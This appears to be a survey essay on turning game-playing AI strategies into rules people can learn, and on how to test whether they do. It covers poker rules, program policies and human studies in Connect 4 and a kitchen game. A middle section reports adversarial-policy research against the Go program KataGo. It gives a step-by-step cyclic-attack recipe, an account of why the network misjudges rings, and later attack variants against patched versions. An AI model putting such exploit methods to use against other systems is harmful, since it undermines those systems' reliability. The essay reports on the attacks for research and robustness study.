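An opponent who bluffs with a worthless hand wins P if you fold and loses b if you call. If you call with frequency MDF, the bluff earns nothing on average. But this ignores how strong the opponent's hands are likely to be. Ganzfried and Chiswick measure that by the range advantage (RA), which is the probability that the opponent has the better hand, counting a tie as half. Their rule is

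calling frequency = min(MDF, MDF − 0.5·RA + 0.25)

If the opponent bets the size of the pot, MDF is 0.5. With a range advantage of 0.8, the rule gives 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.35, so a player following it calls 35% of the time.

The researchers chose these round numbers so that people could remember them. The best-fitting linear formula had coefficients of 0.904, −0.495 and 0.261. Based on the errors they report over 300,000 solved games, the simple rule is typically off by 5.7 percentage points, MDF alone by 9.3, and a quadratic formula that hardly anyone could use at a table by 3.8.

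Neither paper reports a test with people. Both report how far the rules were from equilibrium play, not how much a player using them would win or lose. Ganzfried and Yusuf point out one reason the difference matters. If you bet one amount with weak hands and another with strong hands, your opponent can work out which you have. A rule can therefore be nearly right for each hand and still lose badly overall. They left a full calculation of these losses to future work.

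*Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (Ganzfried, 2021) proposes a short "cheat sheet" of rules for games whose details players learn only at the last moment. It measures a cheat sheet's quality by the number of rules, the number of comparisons each rule needs, and the most a player could lose by using it. The paper leaves experiments with people to future work, though they might well have exposed a problem.

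One of his examples is a simplified final round of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which the leader has 5 points, the other player has 3, and both must decide how much to bet on answering a question correctly. The leader's cheat sheet has five lines and loses nothing compared with the equilibrium. The last line, however, tells the leader to bet 1 point with probability

(1 − p₁)(1 − 2p₂) / (1 − p₁ + p₁p₂)

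and otherwise to bet 2, where p₁ and p₂ are the two players' chances of answering correctly. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the probability is one in eight. Few contestants could work this out in the studio and then choose at random with the right odds, so a list that is perfect on paper could still do badly in human hands.

### Short programs and explanations in words

Much of the newer work turns policies into short computer programs. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) fitted decision trees to neural networks and converted them into "if" and "else" statements. The trees can test single quantities or the difference between two, such as how far a player has moved since the last frame. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. However, no program of that size matched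 the network on Tennis, and the method failed to control two simulated walking robots.

Some tasks need very little code. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, trained a program that balances a pole on a moving cart and gets the maximum score with a single test. It pushes the cart left if

−0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0

and right otherwise. Here x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and the speed at which the angle is changing. Anyone can read this program, but nobody could do the arithmetic at every step while balancing the pole. A person would need something like "push towards the side the pole is leaning". That sentence keeps only the angle and drops everything else, so it is a new and simpler strategy, and researchers would have to measure its machine benchmark separately.

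Hu and colleagues also show that simplifying a policy at the end of training can badly hurt its performance. An earlier method trained a weighted mixture of many possible programs and then kept only the most likely one. In a task with a simulated robot called Ant, the score dropped suddenly when the method discarded the other programs, and another equally long round of training did not restore it. DiPRL instead pushes the mixture towards a single program throughout training, so there is little left to discard at the end.

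Language models can put such programs into words. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes programs that choose between rules of thumb for scheduling jobs, and a language model can optionally explain the programs. The paper suggests checking that the explanation mentions only things in the program and gets the direction of each effect right. These checks would catch invented reasons, but an explanation could pass them and still give a minor factor as the main one. This paper, too, leaves studies with people to future work.

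Many researchers avoid such studies because they are expensive. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, made about 40,000 small policies and used two measurements in place of human judgement. They used the time a policy takes to choose an action to estimate the effort of working out one move, and its size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. These measurements are useful for comparing thousands of programs. MIPlain's rule would probably score better than MIGO's, since counting pairs takes fewer steps, but the measurements cannot show whether a player knows what a pair is.

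### Fidelity and retained value

Fidelity counts matching actions, whereas retained value measures how much of the source agent's performance survives the simplification:

retained value = J(extracted strategy) / J(source agent)

where J is the expected return, or the win rate in a game that players simply win or lose.

Fidelity can be low without loss of value. In the version of the monkey game with the largest rewards at the top, all six top nodes are equally good to reveal first. If the agent always starts with the leftmost one and a player picks one at random, they will agree only one time in six, but the player loses nothing. AI-Interpret avoids this problem by accepting any click the formula allows.

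Hu and colleagues give a formula for how much value a program loses when part of it is deleted:

J(simplified) − J(original) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ m · (Q_keep − Q_del) ]

Here m is the weight that the original policy gave to the deleted branches, Q_keep and Q_del are the average values of acting on the remaining and deleted branches, respectively, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The loss is small if the policy rarely used the deleted branches or if the remaining ones are nearly as good. Deleting a large part of a policy can therefore do less harm than deleting a small part.

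AI-Interpret's results also show how little we can learn about value from counting decisions. Its formulas were based on about 53% of the recorded decisions in the version with the largest rewards at the bottom and about 52% in the version with equal rewards, yet the first flowchart kept 94.5% of the return and the second only 75.3%. The share of decisions used is not quite the same as fidelity, because a formula may agree with the agent on some of the decisions that the algorithm dropped.

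Fidelity also depends on which situations the researchers check. Hu and colleagues' formula averages over situations that the simplified program reaches, which can differ from those the original reaches. In 2025, Kohler and colleagues compared two ways of training a small policy to copy a network. One used situations from the network's own games. The other used situations that the small policy reached, with the network's choice as the correct answer, and it produced better policies on the control tasks and simulated robots. This is probably because the small policy's mistakes can lead to situations that the network never reaches. People make mistakes too, so researchers should also measure fidelity in the positions that human players reach.

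### What people's success says about the agent

People planned better with AI-Interpret's flowcharts in two of the three versions of the game. This is good evidence that they could use the flowcharts but weaker evidence that they could understand the optimal policies behind them. In the version with equal rewards, even someone who followed the flowchart perfectly would earn only three quarters of what the optimal policy earns. The remaining quarter depends on decisions that the flowchart gets wrong, so people's success with the flowchart can't show whether they would have understood those decisions.

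AI-Interpret drops the clusters of decisions with the lowest scores, and a cluster can score low because its decisions are hard to describe, so the missing decisions are not a random sample. If the hard cases were dropped, people's success shows that they can understand the simplified strategy, but not that they can understand the agent.

The dropped decisions may be unimportant quirks. This is a reasonable view of the version with the largest rewards at the top, where the flowchart lost only 2% of the return. But rare failures barely change an average. Suppose the simplified strategy does something that loses 40 points in one episode in 1,000. The average falls by only 0.04 points, too little to notice in a return of about 40. Such failures matter to someone who wants to know what the agent will do in unusual situations, even if a person who only wants to score well can ignore them.

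Researchers drop a cluster when its decisions are hard to describe with the predicates they have written, which doesn't prove that people can't understand the agent. A better predicate might make the decisions easy to describe, as counting pairs did for noughts and crosses. Researchers could keep the dropped cases and ask people who have learned the strategy what the agent would do in them. If these people do no better than people who have never seen the strategy, the researchers should claim only that people understood the simplified version.

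## Choosing the game and the opponent

Teaching people a good strategy produces useful results only if the game lets them benefit from it. The game should have a strategy that people rarely find by themselves and that wins clearly more often than ordinary play. Luck should have little effect on the result, and players should have room to improve. The opponent matters as much as the game, because the same strategy can win nearly every game against one program and none against another.

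### What makes a game suitable

Teaching a strategy adds little if most people would find it on their own. Ai and colleagues' trials had this problem with ordinary noughts and crosses. In Brinkmann and colleagues' all-human groups, by contrast, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy.

Experts can misjudge how hard a strategy is to find. In the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook, the side with the queen can force a win from most positions. In *How God plays chess*, Friedel (2018) recalls that top players at a tournament in New Jersey called this easy, then repeatedly failed to win against a computer that defended perfectly. Peter Leko, then 14, also failed at first, but he worked out a method in his head that night and won with flawless play the next morning. Researchers should therefore test untaught players before the experiment, and expect some of them to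 keep thinking between sessions.

The strategy must also win much more often than unaided play. In blackjack the difference is so small that it takes thousands of hands to detect. Chess and Go have no dice or hidden cards, so a single game is better evidence than a single hand of blackjack. Programs that choose some moves at random do add a little luck.

Players have little room to improve if they already win nearly every game, and they may give up if they never win. In *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, Jansen (1992) noted that some people found it depressing to hardly ever win, and that motivation became a serious problem in the long run.

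Researchers can adjust the difficulty of a solved endgame by choosing the starting position. A position's depth is the number of moves the winning side needs if both sides play perfectly. Jansen analysed 24 games in which masters reached the queen-against-rook endgame. The players with the queen made 245 moves and wasted the equivalent of 177, or 0.72 per move. Their opponents wasted 0.83 per move, so the wins still came slightly faster than they would have with perfect play on both sides. Against a perfect defender, each move with the queen would have brought the win only 0.28 moves closer on average. If the rules allow 50 moves, such a player can expect to beat a perfect defender from a depth of about 0.28 × 50 = 14. Players would almost never win from much deeper positions or fail from very shallow ones.

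This estimate wrongly assumes that players make mistakes at the same rate at every depth. In a preliminary trial, two master-level players who had not studied the endgame started from a depth of 12 against perfect defence. They wasted 1.5 moves for every move they played, so they got further from a win. A pilot test against the actual opponent is safer than a calculation from other people's games.

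### An opponent with one weakness

A program that plays superbly except in one kind of position makes a better opponent than one that plays badly in general. Hardly anyone can beat it by playing well, so someone who beats it repeatedly has almost certainly exploited its weakness. A generally bad program can lose to many different strategies, so beating it is weak evidence that a player used the one they were taught.

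The Go program KataGo turned out to be such an opponent. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the other player captures the whole group by filling the last of them.

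KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, with the amount of search measured in "visits". At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, an "adversary", solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and could query KataGo's network about any position. The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a new adversary, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

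The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. But the adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also let the public play it on KGS, an online Go server, where it had a novice's rank after more than 2,300 games.

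### The cyclic attack

The adversary beats KataGo by capturing a large ring of its stones. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post about the research, turns this cyclic attack into a recipe for human players. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Build a small group in an area that KataGo controls, with just enough space to survive.
2. Let KataGo surround it. The surrounding stones will tend to join up into a ring.
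3. Loosely surround the ring from the outside, so that it cannot connect to KataGo's other stones.
4. Fill the ring's liberties one by one. KataGo will often play elsewhere instead of saving it.
5. Capture the ring.

The player must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In one game that the team analysed in detail, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189 with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

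David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in a comment on the blog post. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, one layer at a time. A simple way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own to the total arriving from one neighbour and pass the result to the next. This works if the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the total can travel round and include the same liberties more than once, so the group looks safer than it is. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, so learning a better method would rarely have helped the network.

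Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. The best evidence is that KataGo's mistake often disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring. Wang and colleagues broke it by swapping the colours of one or two stones, without changing the best move or the safety of any group, and many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position very differently.

### Why a novice can beat the program that beats KataGo

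KataGo beats novices, the adversary beats KataGo, and novices beat the adversary. Game theorists call such a relationship non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Many people, though, expect that anyone who beats a champion at Go must be better than everyone the champion beats.

Rating systems make the same assumption. The Elo system, which chess players use, gives each player a single number and predicts results from the difference:

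expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

To score 97.3% against KataGo, the adversary would have to be rated about 620 points above it. A novice who usually beats the adversary would need an even higher rating. No set of ratings can fit all three results.

This happens because the result of a game depends on how the two players' strategies interact. The adversary gives up a lot of the board to set its trap. This works against KataGo, which fails to save its ring, but a novice who saves the ring keeps the lead. KataGo trained by playing against itself and hardly ever played for a ring, so it never needed to learn this defence.

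Beating KataGo with the cyclic attack therefore shows that a player knows one of KataGo's weaknesses and can exploit it. It does not show that the player is better at Go than a professional who loses to KataGo, or that the attack would work on other opponents. KataGo is an excellent opponent for testing whether people have learned this attack, but researchers who want to test whether people have learned to play well should choose a different one.

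The adversary would be a poor opponent for that purpose because a player can beat it by playing ordinary Go, without knowing the attack. The source agent's style would also be useless against someone who recognises it.

### A person repeats the attack

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur Go player, studied records of the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on KGS at the time. According to *Human games*, a page on the team's website, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. His win rate therefore slightly understates how well he carried out the attack.

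Pelrine also won after giving the program three, five and nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start. With nine stones, a human professional would win almost every game against any opponent, so general skill at Go probably does not explain how Pelrine overcame that disadvantage.

These games resemble the four-step test, with the adversary as the source agent and JBXKata005 as the opponent. The main difference is that Pelrine did much of the extraction himself, working out what mattered from the game records. That is harder than following finished rules, and the results are good evidence that a person can understand this strategy well enough to use it.

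Pelrine's wins are weaker evidence that he understood the adversary's whole policy. The adversary often plays strange moves near the edge of the board, and it sometimes fails to capture a ring when it could. The team found that it had missed a chance to capture in four of ten games it lost. A strong human player can leave out the strange moves and avoid the mistakes, so Pelrine may well have played the attack better than the adversary while matching few of its moves.

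The results also come from one expert, who was an author of the paper and had analysed the adversary's play for the team. The lack of a comparison group matters less than usual for judging whether he could have won without the attack, since even top professionals normally lose to such programs, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness since KataGo's release in 2019. It is a bigger problem for judging what helped him, because a player of his strength might have done just as well after hearing only that KataGo misjudges rings.

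Pelrine's games also don't show how many people could learn the attack. According to the blog post, most readers probably could not beat the program even with the recipe, because it requires good general Go skills. If researchers taught the attack to novices, the taught and untaught groups might both lose every game, and the measured effect of the explanation would be zero even if the taught novices had understood the idea. Wang and colleagues report that people other than Pelrine have since used the attack against KataGo and four other programs, but these were not controlled experiments either.

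### New opponents as a test of understanding

Pelrine also played nine games against Leela Zero, a different Go program, and won six. The adversary had won only 8 of 132 games against it, or 6.1%. The difference might be because Pelrine had understood something general about the attack, while the adversary had only learned to beat KataGo.

The comparison is unfair, however, because the settings were different. Leela Zero used 4,096 visits per move against Pelrine and up to 40,000 against the adversary. More search makes the attack harder, at least against KataGo. Pelrine did beat Leela Zero once at 100,000 visits, but *Human games* does not give the number of attempts, so we can't calculate a win rate. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because it chose its moves by predicting KataGo's, and Leela Zero repeatedly played different ones.

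Even a 6.1% win rate against Leela Zero is high for a program that loses to novices, and those wins also came from the cyclic attack. In a comment on the blog post, the team noted that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-rated player would still rank among the best 250 players. A low win rate can be good evidence that a strategy works if players who haven't been taught it almost never win.

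Beating a new opponent is better evidence of understanding than beating the old one again. A player who had memorised a sequence of moves would not know what to do once Leela Zero replied differently from KataGo. Pelrine had to recognise when a ring was forming and adapt his plan. But Wu tested Leela Zero on particular positions and found that it misjudges rings much as KataGo does, so these games show that Pelrine could use the attack on another program with the same weakness.

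Players who understand why the attack works should also know when it will fail. Researchers could test this before anyone plays a game, by showing players a new opponent's replies in a few positions and asking whether the attack would succeed. Some informal evidence suggests that people do understand the attack in this sense. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that people can easily tell novices how to defend against it.

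### KataGo's defences and the later attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 test games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. Anyone who had learned the original attack perfectly might have done just as badly. Researchers running this kind of experiment therefore need to report the opponent's exact version and amount of search, and measure the machine benchmark against the same version.

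The defence worked only against the attack it was designed for. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked newer networks and found more variations. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, describes Pelrine's attempts to learn them:

| Attack | Adversary's results | Pelrine's results |
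|---|---|---|
| "Gift" attack | 91% against the December 2023 network at 512 visits | Won at 1 visit; several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed |
| "Continuous" cyclic attack | 65% against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits | Won at 512 visits after more than 20 attempts |
| "Big" cyclic attack | 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits | Beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits after two failures |

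In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, the adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. KataGo then needs to capture a stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that should have been dead survives.

Pelrine could explain this and could build the right positions, but at 256 and 512 visits KataGo did not offer the gift. The team suspects that the attack also depends on a delicate balance of move values, so that KataGo rates no move elsewhere on the board much higher, and on KataGo not searching the local area deeply enough to find the danger. This takes more precision as visits increase, and the team describes it as difficult for humans to learn.

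It is likely that Pelrine understood the visible part of the gift attack and that nobody had managed to put the rest into words. His results at 512 visits, taken alone, might suggest that he had not understood the attack, but a program that followed only the visible part might have failed too. The adversary's 91% win rate does not settle this, because it measures how well the source agent played, not how well a program would play using only instructions a person could follow.

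The team concluded from Pelrine's small number of attempts that the big cyclic attack was much easier to learn than the continuous one. But he learned it last, after months of practice with similar attacks. To separate the effect of practice from the difficulty of each attack, researchers would need several players who learned the attacks in different orders.

Tseng and colleagues also tried stronger defences. They trained KataGo against nine successive adversaries, each of which had learned to beat the latest version. A final adversary still beat the resulting KataGo in 90% of games, and in 42% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. They then trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can pass information directly between distant points. According to *Vision transformer*, a page about that experiment, the program was just short of superhuman strength and remained vulnerable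 to cyclic attacks. This counts against the part of Wu's explanation about the type of network, but not the part about the rarity of rings in training.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests do not measure how vulnerable networks from 2025 and 2026 are. The release notes for KataGo 1.16.5 list experimental support for training transformers. Tseng and colleagues' result suggests that changing the network type would not by itself stop the attack, but anyone using a current KataGo as the opponent would have to test the attack again.

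### A perfect opponent

A perfect opponent has no weakness to exploit. In 1977 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win the queen-versus-rook endgame against his chess program, Belle. Jansen and *(Game-)tree searcher search*, an article about the pioneers of computer chess, both give the year as 1977, but Friedel places the challenge in the early 1980s.

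Belle used a database that Thompson had calculated for every position in the endgame. The calculation starts from positions where the game is decided and works backwards one move at a time. It finds the depth of every position from which one side can force a win, meaning the number of moves the win takes. Belle could therefore always choose a move that delayed defeat as long as possible.

Browne had the queen and started from a depth of 31, the greatest in this endgame. He had 50 moves to win, so he could waste 19 and still succeed. By move 33 he had wasted 20, so even perfect play from then on would not have won until move 51, and he did not win. After a week of preparation he tried again from almost the same position, rotated on the board, and won on the 50th move. Haworth (2003), in *Reference fallible endgame play*, adds that Browne used the computer's analysis of the first game to prepare.

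The result of each game, a win or a failure to win in time, is a poor measure of how well Browne played. The starting position was a win in theory, and strong players rarely throw the win away completely in this endgame. Given unlimited moves, he would probably have won both games. He could waste at most 19 moves and still win in time, so a single extra wasted move could change the result.

The number of moves is much more informative. Because Belle never made a mistake, every move beyond the minimum was Browne's own error:

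wasted moves = moves played + depth remaining − starting depth

In the second game this gives 50 + 0 − 31 = 19. Jansen stops the first game at move 45 with a depth of 9 remaining, which gives 45 + 9 − 31 = 23. Haworth's list of errors also gives 19 for the second game, but it gives 27 for the first.

Dividing the number of wasted moves by the number of moves played lets us compare games of different lengths. By Jansen's figures, Browne wasted an average of 0.51 moves for each one he played in the first game and 0.38 in the second. His average progress towards the win per move rose from 0.49 to 0.62. Donald Michie, who proposed the three grades of machine learning, and Ivan Bratko called this second measure "path efficiency".

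Browne may not have learned much, although a study that counted only wins would have recorded an improvement from 0% to 100%. The two games were similar until move 31, and Jansen thought Browne was perhaps slightly lucky to reach a repeating pattern that led straight to the win. Haworth estimated Browne's skill from the quality of each move and found remarkably similar profiles in the two games.

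The same measure would not work for Pelrine's games, because nobody knows the perfect move in most Go positions and the attack relied on KataGo's mistakes. The adversary wasted many moves by any normal standard and still won. Counting moves makes sense when the aim is to play well against perfect defence, but wins and captured rings are better measures of whether a player can exploit a particular weakness.

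### Opponents between perfect and weak

A perfect player is not always the hardest opponent for people. Belle apparently chose at random between equally good moves, although some would have made Browne's next decision harder. Jansen wrote programs that sometimes chose slightly worse moves when they predicted that people would reply badly. The predictions were based on simple observations about human players, such as their fondness for giving check. On average, people made larger errors against these programs than against a standard database program. The machine benchmark would not reveal this difference in difficulty, because a program that follows instructions without error does not share people's habits.

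Haworth proposed a range of opponents whose skill researchers could set with a single number, c. When the opponent is losing, the chance that it picks a move is roughly proportional to dᶜ, where d is the number of moves it could still hold out afterwards. If c is 0, all moves are equally likely, and as c grows, its play approaches perfection. If c is 20 and the opponent must choose between holding out for 11 moves and for 10, it picks the better move 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times as often as the other.

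With such an opponent, researchers could choose a level at which untaught players win some games but not most. They would know exactly how often the opponent makes mistakes, and those mistakes would be spread over many kinds of position, so players could not exploit the same weakness in every game. However, the method needs a complete database, so it works for small endgames but not for Go.

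## Teaching the players and choosing comparison groups

After choosing a suitable game and opponent, researchers have to find players, teach them the strategy and choose a comparison group. These choices can change the outcome even if the strategy and the opponent stay the same, as two sets of experiments show. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) had 75 novices watch an expert agent play the board game Connect 4, with or without comments on its moves. Bastani and colleagues had 2,328 people play their virtual kitchen game, and most of them saw a single tip while they played.

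### Recruiting players and giving them practice

Das and colleagues accepted only novices, who had plenty to learn. How much a tip helps also depends on the player's skill. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm chose its tips using data from the slowest quarter of earlier players. In the harder version of the game, in which the chef leaves, it predicted that its tip would save such players 4.4 time steps but the average player only 1.8. The same tip might do almost nothing for strong players.

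Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but they can become different if people drop out. In *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri report that 1,965 people started the harder version and that the analysis includes 1,011 of them. The researchers excluded people for reasons such as failing an attention check or not finishing in 45 steps. They ran all the groups at the same time, so changes in who was signing up affected every group alike. But if a confusing tip made more weak players exceed the step limit, excluding those players would make the tip look better than it was. Researchers should therefore report the number of exclusions in each group.

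Practice should teach people the controls without giving away the strategy. In the kitchen game, people practised with three identical chefs and a different dish, so they learned how to assign jobs but not who was good at what. In the harder version, people then played two rounds with a full staff. Every group saw the same tip in those rounds, "Chef should never plate", so that no group would have an advantage when the chef left.

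Those two rounds also taught people something they later had to unlearn. The server takes 12 steps to cook a burger, compared with 4 for the chef and 8 for the sous-chef, so in a full kitchen the server should never cook. After the chef leaves, the server has to cook twice. When the researchers asked people who had only played with a full staff to imagine the chef leaving, their most common advice was that the server shouldn't cook. The best strategy without the chef might have seemed less strange to people who had never played with a full staff.

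### Rules, examples, commentary and corrections

Researchers can give players rules, such as the instructions for noughts and crosses, or show them examples of the agent's play and let them work out the strategy. Commentary combines the two by giving a reason for each move.

Commentary can fail because it contains too much. Das and colleagues also tested 105 people on Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The full comments gave several reasons for each action, such as moving towards the centre, slowing down, reducing tilt and saving fuel. People who read them did no better than people who read nothing. Another group read comments that kept only the urgent reasons and combined repeated ones, and its scores improved significantly more. If the researchers had tested only the full comments, they might have concluded that people could not learn from this agent.

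Advice can also be given as a correction, as *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability* describes for Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The agent rates each possible action on twelve factors and gives each factor a weight. One factor is whether the action discards a card that the team can do without. Its weight was 0.8 in an agent trained by playing with copies of itself and 0.1 in a version fitted to one person's decisions. That person can act on the advice to value these discards more, but a target of 0.8 would be of little use because people do not know their own weights. However, the researchers tested the corrections by applying them to a program, so it is unclear whether they help people.

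### Visible aids, instructions and pay

The kitchen players could see their tip throughout, but the Connect 4 players saw comments only while watching the expert, not while playing. A study can easily test both conditions. Suppose taught players win 70% of their games with the instructions in view and 60% without them, while untaught players win 45%. Then teaching raises the win rate by 25 percentage points when players can see the instructions and by 15 when they have to rely on memory.

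The instructions researchers give players also affect what the results show. Players who are told only to win may understand the strategy but ignore it because they think it is bad. If players are told to follow the strategy, their moves show whether they can carry it out, but not whether they would choose to. The kitchen players were free to ignore their tip.

Players may also react to the source of the advice. Das and colleagues did not tell players that the expert was an AI agent, so that opinions of AI would not affect the results. Bastani and colleagues ran a pilot in which some players read that an AI algorithm had produced the tip. Knowing this made no significant difference to how many players followed the tip or how well they played, but only 90 people completed the pilot, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

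Das and colleagues paid everyone $5 for about 20 minutes, while Bastani and colleagues added bonuses for speed. After the chef left, players earned $0.75 for finishing a round in 34 steps, the fewest possible, $0.35 for 35 or 36 steps, and $0.15 for 37 or 38. A player who can reliably finish in 36 steps might consider an unfamiliar method that will either take 34 steps or earn no bonus. In any one round, the new method pays better only if it works more than 47% of the time, since 0.35 / 0.75 ≈ 0.47. Paying for results can discourage people from trying a strategy they do not yet trust. The payment rule should also be the same for every group, which was not always true in the flowchart experiments.

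### What each comparison group rules out

Suppose the taught group in the noughts-and-crosses example wins 60% of its games. The table gives imaginary results for five groups that the researchers could compare it with.

| Comparison group | Win rate | What its result helps to rule out as the reason for the taught group's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no teaching and takes the test immediately | 35% | Skill that people already had |
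| Spends the teaching time playing | 42% | Extra practice |
| Watches the agent's games without explanation | 45% | Seeing good moves |
| Learns which move the agent would make in each practice position, but not why | 50% | Knowing the agent's moves |
| Reads plausible but useless advice | 43% | Extra effort or confidence from receiving any advice |

The taught group leads the untaught group by 25 percentage points and the group that knew only the moves by 10. The 25-point lead is the right figure for someone deciding whether to offer the lesson at all. If the researchers claim that the reasons behind the moves helped people, they should report the 10-point lead. Michie's criterion requires a comparison with people who had the same examples, whom the taught group leads by 15 points.

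The group given useless advice is the hardest comparison group to design. Its advice has to be as convincing as the real advice and take as long to read, but it must not make people play worse, because that would exaggerate the taught group's lead. Researchers therefore also need a group with no advice to check whether the useless advice did harm.

### The Connect 4 study

In Connect 4, two players take turns dropping discs into a seven-column grid, and the first to get four in a row wins. Das and colleagues' participants played two practice games and three scored games. They then stepped through three games played by the expert and played three more scored games. They always moved first. Their opponent was an agent trained with MuZero, a reinforcement learning algorithm that plans ahead using a learned model of the game.

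There were five groups of 15 people, and what they saw alongside the expert's moves differed:

| What people saw | Average change in score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the move | −0.039 | 0.222 |
| The move, such as "Play column 4" | −0.041 | 0.114 |
| The move and how its estimated value compared with those of the other moves | −0.104 | 0.346 |
| The move and the correct reason, according to rules written by experts | 0.256 | 0.318 |
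| The move and a reason chosen by State2Explanation | 0.215 | 0.194 |

State2Explanation is a pair of neural networks, one for board positions and one for explanations. Training moves each position closer to the explanation that fits it and farther from the others. For a new move, the system picks the closest of nine ready-made explanations, such as "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance". It picked the right one about 88% of the time.

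The researchers compared the groups with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation between group averages by the variation within groups. This ratio, F, is usually close to 1 if the groups differ only by chance. They reported F(4,70) = 8.56. If the groups differed only by chance, the probability of an F at least this large would be below 0.001. The 4 is the number of groups minus one, and the 70 is the number of people minus the number of groups.

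The averages and standard deviations in the table give a smaller value, about 6.4, which is still very unlikely to be due to chance. For the comparison between State2Explanation's reasons and no information, they give t ≈ 2.75, whereas the paper reports 3.08. The researchers' correction for multiple comparisons requires about 2.80, so this result is less secure than the reported value suggests, because the recalculated value falls slightly below that threshold.

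The comparison groups are a strength of the study. People who saw no information about the moves still watched the same games and played as many of their own, so neither practice nor watching good play explains the difference. Knowing the expert's moves does not explain it either. No group received plausible but useless reasons, though the group that saw the values of moves came close, because it read extra information and did not improve.

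Asking participants whether they had improved would have been a poor substitute for these comparisons. Participants in every group tended to agree that their play had improved, including those who saw no explanations and whose average score fell slightly.

### A score that rewards what the explanations teach

The outcome was not the share of games won. Das and colleagues gave each move points, using values they had also used to train agents, and divided the total by the number of moves:

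score = (sum of points for the player's moves) / (number of moves)

A winning move earns 10 points and blocking an opponent's win earns 5. Making an unblocked three in a row earns 1 point, as does a move that helps to control the centre. Other moves earn nothing.

A player can lose and still get a higher score than someone who wins. Suppose one player wins in ten moves, of which one makes three in a row and two are in the centre. Their score is (10 + 1 + 2) / 10 = 1.3. Another player who blocks three threats, makes two moves in the centre and loses after ten moves scores (15 + 2) / 10 = 1.7.

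The explanations named the same things that earned points. People who read them were in effect learning the scoring rules, while the other groups had to work out good play for themselves. Some of the improvement is probably real, since winning and blocking earn the most points and matter in any game of Connect 4. But people could also have raised their scores by making more rows of three without winning more often. State2Explanation's group averaged 0.254 points per move more than the group that saw no information, or about 2.5 points in a ten-move game, which is half the reward for a single block. The paper reports win rates for its agents but not for its human players, so it does not show whether the explanations helped people beat the opponent.

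### What the study shows about the agent

The researchers chose the concepts from published Connect 4 strategy and wrote rules that detect them on the board. If a move blocks a row of three, the correct explanation is that it blocks a win, even if a beginner dropped the disc there by accident. The explanations therefore describe what the moves achieve, not how the agent chose them.

They also leave out much of the agent's play. Of the 327,638 expert moves in the data used to develop State2Explanation, 49% matched none of the concepts. The explanation for each of these was "a generic move not tied to a particular strategy". Some of them may have prepared a win several turns later. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not cover moves whose benefit comes later, although planning ahead is a large part of what makes an agent strong.

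The study is good evidence that comments based on expert concepts can teach novices to make more of the moves those experts value, but weak evidence that anyone understood the agent. Another group could have read a page about blocking, rows of three and the centre without seeing the agent play. If that group had improved just as much, the agent would have contributed only examples to the lesson.

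### How the kitchen algorithm chose its tips

Bastani and colleagues' tips did come from an agent. The researchers first recorded people playing without tips and trained a neural network to play the same game well. They then estimated Q*(s, a), the expected result of taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. The algorithm goes through the recorded games and calculates what would change if people had followed each possible tip:

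best tip = the ρ that maximises (1/k) Σᵢ Σₜ Q*(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ ⊕ ρ)

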